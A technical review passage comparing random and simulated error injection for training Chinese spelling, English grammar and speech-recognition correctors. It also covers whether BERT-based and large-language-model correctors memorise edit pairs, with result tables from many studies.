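The corrector trained on random data made fewer false changes, even though that data's higher error rate should have made it more willing to change things. The likely reason is that the simulated errors are unevenly distributed. Each character's most frequent misspelling makes up 58.7% of errors, compared with 13.8% under uniform replacement. At those shares, the most frequent misspelling appears more often in the simulated data than in the random data if the simulated data alters at least 2.4% of characters. Altering one or two characters in a 40-character sentence (2.5 to 5%) is enough to pass that threshold.

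Yu and colleagues also measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a corrector's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated corrector is 70% confident in each of 100 predictions, about 70 of them are right. The researchers left out characters for which the corrector gave every change a probability below 10%, because these easy cases would have obscured the results for the rest. On SIGHAN 13, the calibration error was 0.104 for the corrector trained on random replacements and 0.163 for the one trained on simulated errors, which was overconfident. One would expect this if real misspellings are less concentrated on a few common substitutions than simulated ones.

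How much the over-correction matters depends on how many sentences contain errors. If recall is treated as the share of faulty sentences that the corrector repairs, the SIGHAN 15 figures can be applied to a text in which 100 of 1,000 sentences contain an error. The simulated-error corrector would repair 77 sentences and spoil 134 correct ones, while the random-error corrector would repair 51 and spoil 65. Neither is fit to run unsupervised on such text, but the random-error corrector does less damage despite its lower F1. If spoiling a sentence does as much harm as repairing one does good, simulated errors are better only when more than about 22% of sentences are faulty.

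The false positive rates on SIGHAN 13 deserve little weight because the test probably contains only about 29 correct sentences. The rates of 17.2% and 37.9% match 5 and 11 sentences out of 29, and most of the other rates that Yu and colleagues report for this test also fit a total of 29.

### Using random errors to clean simulated ones

Some simulated misspellings aren't errors at all, which also causes over-correction. Yu and colleagues found that this was true of 11.3% of those they checked. For example, the Chinese words for "he" and "she" sound the same, and one simulated misspelling changed "I've heard what she said" to "I've heard what he said".

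The remedy relies on the better calibration of correctors trained on random replacements. Yu and colleagues trained a second BERT corrector, the filter, on 9 million news sentences with uniformly drawn errors. They ran it on the simulated data and measured its confidence in restoring each original character. The filter has low confidence when both the original character and its replacement fit the sentence, because no single replacement was common in its training data. Yu and colleagues put the original character back wherever the confidence fell below a threshold, then trained the final corrector on the filtered data.

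This raised F1 from 78.9 to 82.3 on SIGHAN 13, from 64.3 to 69.5 on SIGHAN 14 and from 73.4 to 76.1 on SIGHAN 15. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, which use a different scoring method.) However, Yu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and reported the best one for each test. The best threshold was high for formal texts and low for informal ones. Someone with a new kind of text wouldn't know which to pick, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than they would get in practice.

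They also report results with a threshold of 0.01 on all three tests, this time using the official SIGHAN scoring. Next to their scores for the unfiltered corrector, these give a more sober picture:

| Test | F1, unfiltered | F1, filtered | False positive rate, unfiltered | False positive rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGHAN 13 | 80.0 | 89.2 | 37.9 | 10.3 |
| SIGHAN 14 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
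| SIGHAN 15 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

The drop in over-correction holds up on every test. The gain in F1 doesn't, since the filtered corrector does worse on SIGHAN 14.

The filter also has to be good. When Yu and colleagues trained it on only 5,000 sentences, F1 on SIGHAN 14 was 59.6, presumably because a poor filter throws away many genuine errors. Filtering the simulated data with a corrector trained on that same data lowered F1 on all three tests. Mixing the random and simulated corpora was much simpler and required no threshold. It raised F1 by 4.9 points on SIGHAN 13 and by less than a point on the other two tests, and it reduced false positives on all three.

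### Random errors as a first stage in grammar correction

Grammar correction is broader than Chinese spelling correction, in which every error replaces one character with another. Learners leave words out, choose the wrong tense and put words in the wrong order, so most grammar correctors rewrite the whole sentence. Researchers usually *pre-train* such a corrector on millions of injected errors, then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller set of real errors. Fine-tuning can undo mistaken patterns the corrector learned from the injected errors. So for someone with real data, simulated errors are only more useful than random ones if their advantage remains after fine-tuning.

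Random errors are a strong baseline for training spelling and grammar correctors. In *Neural Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Unsupervised Pre-training on Synthetic Data*, Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Heafield built a confusion set for each word from up to 20 suggestions by the spell checker Aspell. The set for "student" contains "students", which is a plausible grammar mistake, but also "strident" and "stunt". They aimed to alter about 15% of the words in 100 million news sentences. 70% of the time, they replaced the word with one drawn uniformly from its confusion set, and otherwise they deleted the word, inserted another or swapped two adjacent words. They also scrambled letters in 10% of the words.

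They tested on two collections. W&I+LOCNESS combines texts by learners at many levels with essays by native English students, and FCE contains exam answers by upper-intermediate learners. The scores are F0.5:

| Training | W&I+LOCNESS | FCE |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 26.8 | 34.0 |
| Real errors only | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| Random errors, then real ones | 48.9 | 52.7 |

The corrector trained only on random errors fixed just a tenth or so of the errors in W&I+LOCNESS. But training on random errors before real ones added 6.5 points on W&I+LOCNESS and 5.2 on FCE. The resulting system won both tracks it entered in BEA 2019, the field's main competition that year. Grundkiewicz and colleagues didn't test simulated errors, so their result shows that random errors are useful but not whether simulated ones would have been better.

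### Random noise against back-translation

Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) compared simulated errors with random ones in *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*. They generated the simulated errors by back-translation. Their random method was very crude. It replaced half of the words with a placeholder symbol, deleted 15%, inserted a random word after another 15% and left the other 20% unchanged.

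In one experiment they added about 1.4 million sentences of injected errors to 561,000 real pairs and trained on everything at once. The test was a sample of 2,377 learner sentences from the BEA 2019 data:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors only | 46.6 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Real errors and back-translation | 42.5 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
| Real errors and random noise | 48.9 | 25.7 | 41.4 |

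Random noise scored higher only because F0.5 favours precision. With F1, back-translation would lead by 36.1 to 33.7. As in Chinese spelling, the simulated errors produced a corrector that finds more mistakes but also makes more wrong changes. The placeholder may also have helped random noise, like the masks of Wu and colleagues, because it never occurs in real text.

The order of the two methods reversed when Kiyono and colleagues pre-trained on the injected errors and fine-tuned on the real pairs. Back-translation then needed less data than random noise to reach a given score, so here the advantage of simulated errors did survive fine-tuning. The corrector scored 41.1 with 1.4 million back-translated sentences, 44.5 with 14 million and 45.9 with 70 million. When they trained on the injected and real errors together, going from 1.4 to 14 million back-translated sentences did not raise the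 score (40.4 and 40.3), and they suspect the injected errors drowned out the real ones.

Even these simulated errors needed some randomness. A back-translation model that always outputs its most probable sentence introduces very few errors, and adding its output to the training data produced a worse corrector than using no injected errors. Kiyono and colleagues fixed this by adding a random number to each candidate's score during generation.

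They also added random typos to the back-translated data for their best competition system, which combined several models. It scored 69.8 on the BEA 2019 test, while Grundkiewicz and colleagues' system, built on random spell-checker errors, scored 69.5. The two teams' methods differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the system built on random errors was not far behind.

### Each method fixes the errors it can produce

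White and Rozovskaya (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction*, held the corrector and the correct sentences fixed and changed only the errors. They took the spell-checker method of Grundkiewicz and colleagues and compared it with the method of the other leading team in the BEA 2019 competition, which Choe, Ham and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training and Sequential Transfer Learning*. That method collects the edits in a small sample of learner writing and applies them in reverse to correct text, at the frequencies in the sample. Where the sample offers no edit for a word, it may make a noun singular or plural, change the form of a verb or replace a preposition. White and Rozovskaya used 2,000 sentences from W&I+LOCNESS as the sample. Their F0.5 scores were:

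| Training data | Spell checker, W&I+LOCNESS | Learner patterns, W&I+LOCNESS | Spell checker, FCE | Learner patterns, FCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million sentences with injected errors | 22.3 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| About 20 million sentences with injected errors | 26.9 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 million sentences with injected errors, plus 14 million words of real learner text | 40.5 | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 |

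On W&I+LOCNESS, which supplied the error patterns, the corrector trained on simulated errors did better than the one trained on random errors, but on FCE it did worse. Misspellings account for most of the gap on FCE. The corrector trained on simulated errors scored 10 on them and the other scored 63, because a sample of 2,000 sentences contains few misspellings and changing a verb form doesn't create any. Misspellings make up about 10% of the errors in FCE, twice their share in W&I+LOCNESS. On verb tense and noun number, the corrector trained on simulated errors did much better on both collections.

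This gap in coverage is easy to close. When White and Rozovskaya ran an ordinary spell checker over the text before passing it to the correctors trained on 20 million sentences, the corrector trained on patterns scored higher on FCE as well, by 34.2 to 30.4. The difference in punctuation is harder to dismiss. The pattern-trained corrector led on punctuation by 9 points on W&I+LOCNESS but trailed by almost 3 on FCE, which suggests that it had partly learned the punctuation habits of one group of writers.

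With ten times as much data, the spell-checker method fell further behind on W&I+LOCNESS, from 2.8 to 4.1 points. This seems to count against the idea that random errors only need more data, but it isn't a proper test because the spell-checker method produces too narrow a range of errors. For example, its confusion set for "walking" includes "talking" and "whaling" but not "walked".

Adding real data to the training mix shrank the differences a lot. With 14 million words of learner text, the gap was 1.7 points on W&I+LOCNESS and half a point on FCE.

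### Does the mix of error types have to be right?

If simulated errors help, the reason could be their variety or their frequencies. Stahlberg and Kumar could vary the two separately because, in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, they trained a model to corrupt a sentence according to a tag for one of 25 error types. The model turns "There were a lot of sheep" into "There was a lot of sheep" for the subject-verb agreement tag and "There were a lot of sheeps" for the noun inflection tag. They could give the corpus any mix of error types by choosing how often to use each tag.

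They began with about 60,000 correct sentences for which they also had the learners' faulty originals. They discarded the originals, generated new faulty versions, and fine-tuned the same starting model on each version of the data. On the BEA 2019 development set, F0.5 was:

| Faulty sentences used for fine-tuning | F0.5 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7 |
| Back-translation without tags | 42.4 |
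| Back-translation with tags, in the mix of the development set | 48.0 |
| The learners' originals | 50.4 |

Training on tagged errors gave about 86% of the improvement that came from training on real ones, compared with 52% for ordinary back-translation. The 86% is slightly inflated, since the mix of errors came from the set used for scoring and 48.0 was the best score among 15 variants. The gap is still striking because both kinds of back-translation were trained on the same real errors.

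The exact mix of error types turned out to matter less than this suggests. Stahlberg and Kumar also corrupted 200 million sentences from the web, pre-trained correctors on them and then fine-tuned on real errors. The final score was 54.7 with the development set's mix, 54.5 with all 25 types equally common, and 51.4 without tags. So an advantage of about 3 points remained after fine-tuning, and it came from the variety of errors rather than from matching the test's mix. The result doesn't show that frequencies are irrelevant, because the corruption model still chose which agreement error to make and where, and it had learned those choices from real writing.

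Stahlberg and Kumar found one case where the mix of errors seemed to be crucial. Native speakers make relatively more punctuation and spelling errors, while learners make more errors with words like "a" and "the". On a test of native writing, a corrector fine-tuned on errors in the native mix scored 42.9. Correctors fine-tuned on learner mixes scored 38.0 to 39.1, and one fine-tuned on real errors, mostly by learners, scored 42.1. Stahlberg and Kumar interpret this as successful adaptation to native English, but the native mix also beat every learner mix on all three tests of learner writing, by 0.4 to 5.7 points, so it may simply be a better mix for training. Its lead over real data is only 0.8 points on about 500 sentences, which is too small to support a conclusion.

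### Training and testing on synthetic errors

In *Synthetic Alone*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding random noise improves simulated Korean errors when no real ones are available. They created recognition errors by turning correct sentences into speech and back into text, then added six kinds of noise, such as changed vowels and stray punctuation. The noise lowered the score at nearly every strength. On real learner data, however, adding noise raised the score from 55.6 to 58.0, so they concluded that synthetic and real data need different treatment.

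The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. "Noise" in the real data meant pairs in which both sentences were correct, which teach a corrector when to leave text alone, while in the synthetic data it meant extra errors. Park and colleagues also tested the correctors trained on synthetic data on more synthetic data, made by the same speech method. Extra training errors that never occur in that test can easily lower the score, whether or not they would help with text that people wrote.

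### Errors from large language models

In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's large language model, to produce human-like errors, and used these errors to help train Llama correctors. The correctors beat the best earlier systems by 0.8 to 6 points of F0.5 in German, Ukrainian and Estonian. Errors from smaller fine-tuned models and from prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also helped. But the comparison with earlier systems doesn't separate the effect of better errors from that of a better corrector.

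More recent work tends to combine methods. *Refining Czech GEC* (2025), for example, trains a Czech grammar corrector on text to which general random errors are added first, then typical Czech ones such as confusing "i" with "y". The Arabic system in *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) guides back-translation with 26 error-type tags, an approach close to Stahlberg and Kumar's. For Romanian legal texts, *RoLegalGEC* (2026) uses random noise, confusion lists or a prompted language model for each error type, depending on how hard the error is to reproduce.

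One reason to combine methods is that language models can't yet reliably make every type of error on request. *RILEC* (2026) covers mistakes that Russian speakers make in English because of their first language. It trained a small language model for each of five error types, rewarding the model whenever a classifier found the intended error in its output. The samples contained the right errors for most types but not for two, so it used rules for those two instead, replacing correct words with wrong ones.

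This evidence doesn't establish whether the older ranking holds for correctors built on large language models. Testing that would require training the same model separately on random and simulated errors, with equal numbers of each inserted into the same sentences. There is reason to expect a smaller difference, because a large model already learns something about human errors from the faulty text in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on a few thousand real errors may teach it the rest.

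Large language models may correct too much. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the SIGHAN tests without any training. On SIGHAN 14 it had higher recall than their BERT corrector (75.1 against 66.3) but much lower precision (48.0 against 62.4), partly because it replaced words that were already correct. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may behave better. If they still overcorrect, the most useful training data for them may be data that teaches them to leave correct text alone. In the Chinese experiments, random errors did that better than simulated ones.

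## Do correctors memorise recurring errors or learn to fix new ones?

A corrector that changes "though" to "thought" may be using the rest of the sentence to identify the right word. It may instead have learned that "though" was usually a mistake for "thought" in its training data, and make the change with little use of the context. Both methods raise the score on a test that repeats the training errors, but only the first helps when the combination of error and correction is new to the corrector.

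Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning mostly teaches BERT correctors to memorise common character swaps. In noisy-channel terms, they claim that the correctors overfit the error model and underfit the language model, because common swaps are much easier to learn than which characters suit which sentence.

In their main example, a corrector had seen two wrong forms of the Chinese word for "sound" in training, one of which is also an ordinary word meaning "stiff". The corrector failed to correct a new misspelling in a sentence about a machine that should make less "shadow", but it changed "stiff" to "sound" where it shouldn't have. Among its five most likely characters for the "shadow" sentence, it ranked the wrong character first and the right one fourth. The two in between resembled the wrong character but made no sense in the sentence.

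Training also converged within a few hundred steps, by which point the updates to the network were tiny and F1 had stopped rising. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised the popular errors. This evidence is weaker because nearly all characters in a training sentence are correct, so the network only has to copy them, and copying is also quick to learn.

### Separate scores for seen and unseen pairs

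A more direct test is to split the errors by whether their edit pair occurs in the training data. Wu and colleagues did this for SIGHAN 15, with a BERT corrector fine-tuned on SIGHAN's training sentences and a BERT without any fine-tuning:

| Model | Edit pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | Seen | 73.5 | 56.8 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Unseen | 10.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
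| BERT without fine-tuning | Seen | 51.5 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | Unseen | 46.3 | 45.0 | 45.6 |

The fine-tuned corrector fixed more than half of the seen errors and almost none of the unseen ones. The model without fine-tuning did nearly as well on the unseen errors as on the seen ones, so the unseen errors were not much harder. The context therefore contained enough information to fix many of them, but the fine-tuned corrector didn't use it.

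Wu and colleagues replaced each wrong character with a mask symbol before giving the sentence to BERT without fine-tuning, so it never had to find the error. The table therefore doesn't show that BERT corrects better without fine-tuning. In *DISC*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran BERT without fine-tuning on the same test, but it had to find the errors as well. It scored an F1 of 3.1 and altered 91% of the correct sentences. (They count whole sentences, so the figure may not be strictly comparable.) A language model that takes no account of the original word will replace it whenever another word is more probable.

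Finding errors can remain harder than correcting them, even after some training. *uChecker* (Li, 2022) trains a small detector on top of a BERT whose weights stay fixed. On SIGHAN 15, adding the detector raised detection F1 from 73.5 to 82.6, while the correction score barely changed, from 88.4 to 88.1.

### A test that rewards memory

SIGHAN 15 is the most widely used test in Chinese spelling correction, and a corrector can do well on it by memorising edit pairs. According to Wu and colleagues, its 1,100 sentences contain only 370 distinct edit pairs, and nearly 70% of those occur in SIGHAN's own training set. The score of 6.3 is therefore based on little more than 110 distinct pairs, although the drop is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

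The overlap grows when researchers also train on the simulated misspellings that Wang and colleagues made with character and speech recognition, as was common by 2023. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling*, Yin and Wan (2023) found about 96% of the distinct pairs in each of the three SIGHAN tests among those simulated errors, while Wang and colleagues had counted 74 to 84%. With such an overlap, a SIGHAN score barely measures how well a corrector handles unseen pairs.

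Yin and Wan consider such evaluations unfair. They trained BART, another pre-trained network, with and without the simulated errors. Adding the errors raised its F1 on SIGHAN 15 from 61.2 to 77.3. On Yin and Wan's own test set, the version trained with the simulated errors scored only 30.0. They report no significant improvement there, but don't give the score without the simulated errors. The gain on SIGHAN could also come partly from having 271,000 more training sentences, whatever errors those contained.

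Wu and colleagues built a test called LEMON to make memorisation less useful. It has over 22,000 sentences from seven domains (games, encyclopedias, contracts, medical care, cars, novels and news) and 7,627 distinct edit pairs. Annotators found and corrected real errors from everyday writing. LEMON has no training set, so a corrector can learn its particular errors beforehand only if they occur in other data.

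### A wider range of training errors

A corrector trained on a few thousand learner sentences sees few kinds of error. Yin and Wan tested training with far more variety. They took about two million news sentences and replaced 5% of the characters with random draws from a very large confusion set, which contained about 167,000 edit pairs for training. They held out other pairs in two ways. For some characters, they withheld a few of the wrong forms and kept the rest. They never misspelled certain other characters in training, so the corrector never had to restore them.

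The table gives F1 per character for plain BERT and for a version that also receives the sound and shape of each character:

| Test errors | Finding the error, BERT | Correcting it, BERT | Correcting it, BERT with sound and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pairs | 96.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| New wrong form of a character misspelled in training | 90.6 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| Character never misspelled in training | 89.3 | 52.4 | 63.9 |

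The drop on unseen pairs is still large, but much smaller than the drop from 64.1 to 6.3. Variety in the training errors is a plausible reason, since memorising a few hundred swaps helps a network little when there are 167,000. However, the two experiments also differ in their test errors. Yin and Wan inject theirs by drawing at random from a confusion set, which often produces nonsense that is easy to spot. That probably explains why their corrector still scored about 90 for finding unseen errors and had trouble mainly with choosing the replacement. It may well do worse at finding real errors that read smoothly.

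The last column suggests that, besides memorising pairs and using context, a corrector can learn that writers confuse characters that sound or look alike, and apply this rule to pairs that were not in its training data. Sound and shape made no difference to seen pairs, but they added 8 points for new wrong forms and over 11 for characters never misspelled in training.

### Masked fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, which they call *masked fine-tuning*, is to mask correct characters, as described earlier. This adds no assumption about how people misspell. If a training pair consists of "I though that was right" and its correction, for example, the method could mask characters in "right" but would leave the error in "though" visible.

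1. The program leaves the wrong word "though" in place, so that the network can still learn from the error.
2. It hides a random 20% of the correct words behind the mask symbol, which might leave "I though ___ was right". (In Chinese it hides characters.)
3. The network has to output the whole correct sentence. It can copy "was" and learn the swap for "though", but it can only restore "that" from the rest of the sentence.

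The procedure does not force the network to use context for the visible words too. The network could in principle treat the masks as a separate task and keep memorising swaps for everything else, so only an experiment can show whether using context carries over from masked words to visible ones.

ECSpell is a test with legal texts, medical texts and official documents, in which about 70% of the edit pairs don't occur in the training set. On the legal texts, masking some of the characters raised the F1 on unseen pairs from 10.0 to 65.9 and on seen pairs from 68.4 to 84.9. Masking 5% of the characters was enough to reach 47.7 on unseen pairs. Performance peaked at 20% and was worse at 50%, which left too little context.

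These numbers are too good to take at face value. ECSpell's errors are injected ones, which people deliberately put into correct sentences. More seriously, Qiao and colleagues discovered that many correct sentences appear in both the training set and the test set, with different errors in them:

| ECSpell texts | Share of training sentences also in the test | Unseen-pair F1, ordinary fine-tuning | Unseen-pair F1, masked fine-tuning |
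|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.7% | 10.0 | 65.9 |
| Medicine | 19.3% | 5.7 | 43.2 |
| Official documents | 28.2% | 7.4 | 42.4 |

An edit pair can therefore be unseen while the correct sentence around it is familiar. This probably helps masked fine-tuning more than ordinary fine-tuning, because a network that has to fill in hidden characters benefits from memorising the sentence, while a network that can copy nearly everything has little need to. Yin and Wan also found that plain BERT corrected errors better in familiar sentences. Its correction F1 was 94.2 on training sentences in which they had swapped the wrong characters for different ones, compared with 81.6 on new sentences.

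Qiao and colleagues removed the duplicates and retrained a later corrector that also uses masking. Its F1 over all pairs fell from 96.2 to 70.0 on the legal texts, from 90.2 to 68.8 on the medical texts and from 90.4 to 77.3 on the official documents. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller training sets. They didn't compare ordinary and masked fine-tuning on the cleaned data. Masking would probably still help, since it added 37.5 points on the medical texts, which had far fewer duplicates than the legal ones, but a gain of 56 points is unlikely.

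LEMON gives a more believable estimate. It has no training set, so Wu and colleagues made one from 34 million correct sentences by replacing one character in each, usually with one that sounds the same or similar. Masking then raised the average F1 from 45.5 to 48.9, or from 44.7 to 48.3 without SIGHAN, which the average includes as an eighth domain. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on contracts to 6.2 on games, and four other correctors built on BERT gained 2.5 to 4.1 points on average. Masking therefore helps modestly with real errors in unfamiliar texts. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from unseen pairs, because Wu and colleagues reported separate scores for seen and unseen pairs only on SIGHAN and ECSpell.

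### Does the share of seen pairs predict the score?

If correctors mostly relied on memory, one would expect them to do best on tests with many seen pairs. Qiao and colleagues counted the seen errors in each test, and the pattern is less tidy than that. All the scores below are for the same kind of corrector, trained separately for the different collections:

| Test | Share of errors with a seen pair | F1 |
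|---|---|---|
| SIGHAN 13, 14 and 15 | 98.5 to 99.3% | 67.7 to 83.7 |
| ECSpell, with duplicates | 41.6 to 54.1% | 90.2 to 96.2 |
| LEMON, seven domains | 58.2 to 70.3% | 34.6 to 67.7 |

ECSpell has the fewest seen pairs but the highest scores, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the duplicated sentences. Even within LEMON, though, scores are only loosely related to the share of seen pairs. Seen pairs make up about 61% of the errors in both the games texts and the medical texts, yet the corrector scored 34.6 on games and 53.9 on medicine.

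This doesn't refute the claim about memorisation, because the tests also differ in vocabulary, style and annotation quality. But it means nobody can infer how much a corrector memorises by comparing scores across tests. "Seen" is also a rough category. For LEMON, Qiao and colleagues count a pair as seen if it is in the confusion set that produced the training errors, whether it appeared in training ten times or ten thousand.

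### Masks or injected errors for a new domain

Wu and colleagues also compared masking with injected errors for a practical problem. Suppose one has plenty of real errors from one domain and wants to correct texts from another, for which only unannotated sentences are available. They had 2.8 million sentence pairs from news, corrected by human editors, and 10,000 unannotated sentences each from medical texts and texts about cars. They could either hide characters in the new sentences and train the network to restore them, or damage the sentences with a confusion set and train it to correct them. F1 in the new domain was:

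| Training data | Medical care | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| News only, masked fine-tuning | 55.3 | 64.1 |
| News and masked sentences, masked fine-tuning | 62.1 | 68.4 |
| News and confusion-set errors, masked fine-tuning | 58.1 | 65.4 |
| News and confusion-set errors, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6 | 59.5 |

Masked sentences helped more than twice as much as injected errors. Wu and colleagues argue that the network had already learned an accurate error model from the editors' corrections. In their view, the new sentences only needed to teach it the language of the new domain, and the confusion set disturbed the error model. That fits the results, but the injected errors were still better than no data from the new domain, so any harm they did was smaller than the benefit. We can't tell from the last row how harmful they were, because there is no matching result for ordinary fine-tuning on news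 alone.

The evidence of harm is clearer on SIGHAN 15, where adding confusion-set errors during fine-tuning lowered F1 from 72.8 to 69.1. Recall rose slightly, but precision fell from 73.0 to 63.9, as one would expect if the network had learned to flag errors that people don't make. Using the confusion set in pre-training instead avoided this harm and gave an F1 of 74.4. Fine-tuning on real errors may have corrected what the network had learned about errors in pre-training, much as it narrowed the gap between injection methods in grammar correction.

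### Rewriting the whole sentence

Liu, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Chinese Spelling Correction as Rephrasing Language Model*, blame memorisation on the way BERT correctors produce their output. An ordinary BERT corrector predicts each output character at the position of the matching input character, which makes it easy to copy or swap characters one at a time. Their corrector, ReLM, receives the faulty sentence followed by one blank per character, and fills in the blanks with the complete corrected sentence. They also hide some of the correct characters in the faulty sentence during training.

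On LEMON, ReLM's average F1 was 51.2, compared with 48.9 for BERT with masked fine-tuning. The difference in over-correction was larger. On ECSpell, ReLM wrongly changed 6.8% of correct sentences, compared with 13.8% for BERT with masked fine-tuning and 12.0% for ordinary BERT. The duplicated sentences make these rates doubtful, but they don't show that masking alone reduces over-correction. This is surprising if over-correction comes mainly from applying memorised pairs regardless of context.

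DISC, a training-free method that Qiao and colleagues add to existing correctors, offers a clue to what is missing. When the corrector chooses a character, DISC gives each candidate a bonus based on how closely it resembles the written character in sound and shape. The written character resembles itself most, so the bonus also discourages needless changes. On LEMON, DISC cut ReLM's false positive rate from 11.7% to 4.5% and raised its average F1 from 50.6 to 53.7, though recall fell slightly. It also made BERT without fine-tuning a usable, very cautious corrector, raising its F1 on SIGHAN 15 from 3.1 to 37.6.

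DISC contains no list of past errors. So a corrector needs some error model, as the 3.1 shows, but general knowledge about which characters people confuse is part of that need. A corrector can acquire this knowledge by memorising pairs, but another way carries over better.

### Large language models

A corrector built on a large language model might memorise less because it starts with a much better language model. Some results support this. Qiao and colleagues cite a method that uses Baichuan2, a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters, without any training on error pairs. It scored an average F1 of 53.2 on LEMON, above ReLM's 50.6, although ReLM had trained on millions of injected errors. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) takes the same approach. These correctors have no fine-tuning set from which to memorise edit pairs.

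*Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports that small BERT correctors are precise but sometimes overfit particular edit pairs, while large models generalise better across domains but make worse corrections overall than fine-tuned small ones. The paper combines the two by using the small model's probabilities in the large model's search for the best sentence.

The contrast looks even starker in *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025), which gives these F1 scores:

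| Corrector | SIGHAN 15 | EC-LAW | MCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT (small) | 83.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |
| ERNIE (small) | 83.8 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| Corrector3-4B (large) | 63.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-CTC (large) | 49.2 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

EC-LAW and MCSC consist of specialised texts. The paper concludes that the small models are brittle and attributes the large models' performance to their world knowledge. The first conclusion is consistent with everything above, but the second needs more support. Scores of 98 and 99.6 are far higher than any corrector's on LEMON, and could mean that the large models trained on very similar sentences. EC-LAW appears to be the legal part of ECSpell, where training on similar sentences inflated earlier scores. If so, the large models may have memorised more than the small ones.

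For English grammar, *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and LLaMA succeed on nearly the same types of error, with a rank correlation of 0.947 between their correction rates. Both do well on articles, prepositions, agreement, noun number and spelling. The paper attributes this to pattern matching on material that is common in pretraining text. That could mean learning a general rule, such as subject-verb agreement, which lets a model correct verbs it has never seen misused, or only memorising individual pairs, such as "recieve" and "receive".

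The seen/unseen split is harder to apply to pretrained models. An edit pair may be absent from the fine-tuning data even though the error occurs thousands of times in the pretraining text, along with people's corrections of it. A convincing test would need errors that can't have been in the training data, such as misspellings of names and products that appeared after the data was collected, in sentences that are also new.

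### When memory helps

Memorising errors can help a corrector. On error pairs seen in training, the fine-tuned corrector of Wu and colleagues beat the model without fine-tuning by 14 points, even though the second model was given the error positions. Their masking experiments also support this. On three LEMON domains, hiding correct characters gave an average F1 of 51.3, while hiding wrong characters gave 47.8. Wrong characters are the network's only evidence of how people misspell, and it does worse with fewer of them.

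Whether memorising errors helps depends on how often they recur. Based on the recall figures on SIGHAN 15, the fine-tuned corrector would fix more errors than the model without fine-tuning only if more than about 83% of the errors were pairs seen in training. The real threshold is lower, because the model without fine-tuning had help finding the errors. A company that corrects search queries from the same users every day may well be above the threshold, but someone who trains on learners' essays and corrects contracts probably isn't.

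Correctors that rely on context also make mistakes. One corrector trained with masked fine-tuning changed "makeup" to "bathing" in a warning about cosmetics, because the sentence went on to recommend keeping the skin clean. It also missed a misspelling of the blood-pressure drug Lotensin, which is hard to correct without knowing the name, though a memorised pair of the misspelling and its correction would have fixed it.

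Memorising a correction is safest when the misspelling is never correct. A corrector can change "teh" to "the" nearly everywhere without reading the rest of the sentence, but it needs the context to choose between "though" and "thought". Few corrections are safe to memorise in Chinese, because people type with software that only produces existing characters, and almost any of them is correct in some context.

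## Do simulated errors help correct real speech and text recognition output?

Simulated errors should be most likely to beat random ones in speech recognition, because a developer can run the recogniser on synthetic speech and collect as many of its mistakes as are needed to train the corrector. The recogniser really makes these mistakes, and only the voice is artificial.

At Apple, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising LM*, did this on a large scale. Synthetic voices read 40 million sentences, a recogniser transcribed them, and a corrector learned to turn the transcripts back into the original text. The researchers tested it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings whose test set has an easy part and a hard part. On the hard part, the corrector lowered the word error rate from 5.3% to 3.6%. (All the error rates below are percentages of words.)

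The traditional way to use plain text is to train a language model on it, without any errors. The recogniser produces several transcripts, and the language model helps choose the one that reads best. Gu and colleagues got 4.1% this way using the same text. The difference between that and the corrector's 3.6% is only a rough measure of what the corrector gained from training on errors, because the corrector can also produce transcripts that the recogniser did not.

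### Random substitutions instead of recognition errors

Gu and colleagues also tried damaging the text by hand-written rules, which they say "did not work in practice", but they give no figures. Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, rebuilt the system independently and did measure the difference. For the random version, a program went through correct sentences and replaced between 10 and 50% of the word pieces (words or fragments of words) with others drawn blindly from a vocabulary of about 10,000. The word error rates were:

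| Correction | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 5.33 |
| Language model | 2.00 | 4.27 |
| Corrector trained on random substitutions | 2.28 | 5.06 |
| Corrector trained on simulated errors | 1.83 | 4.15 |

On the hard part, the corrector trained on simulated errors removed 22% of the errors, and the one trained on random substitutions removed 5%. This gap is much larger than most in grammar correction.

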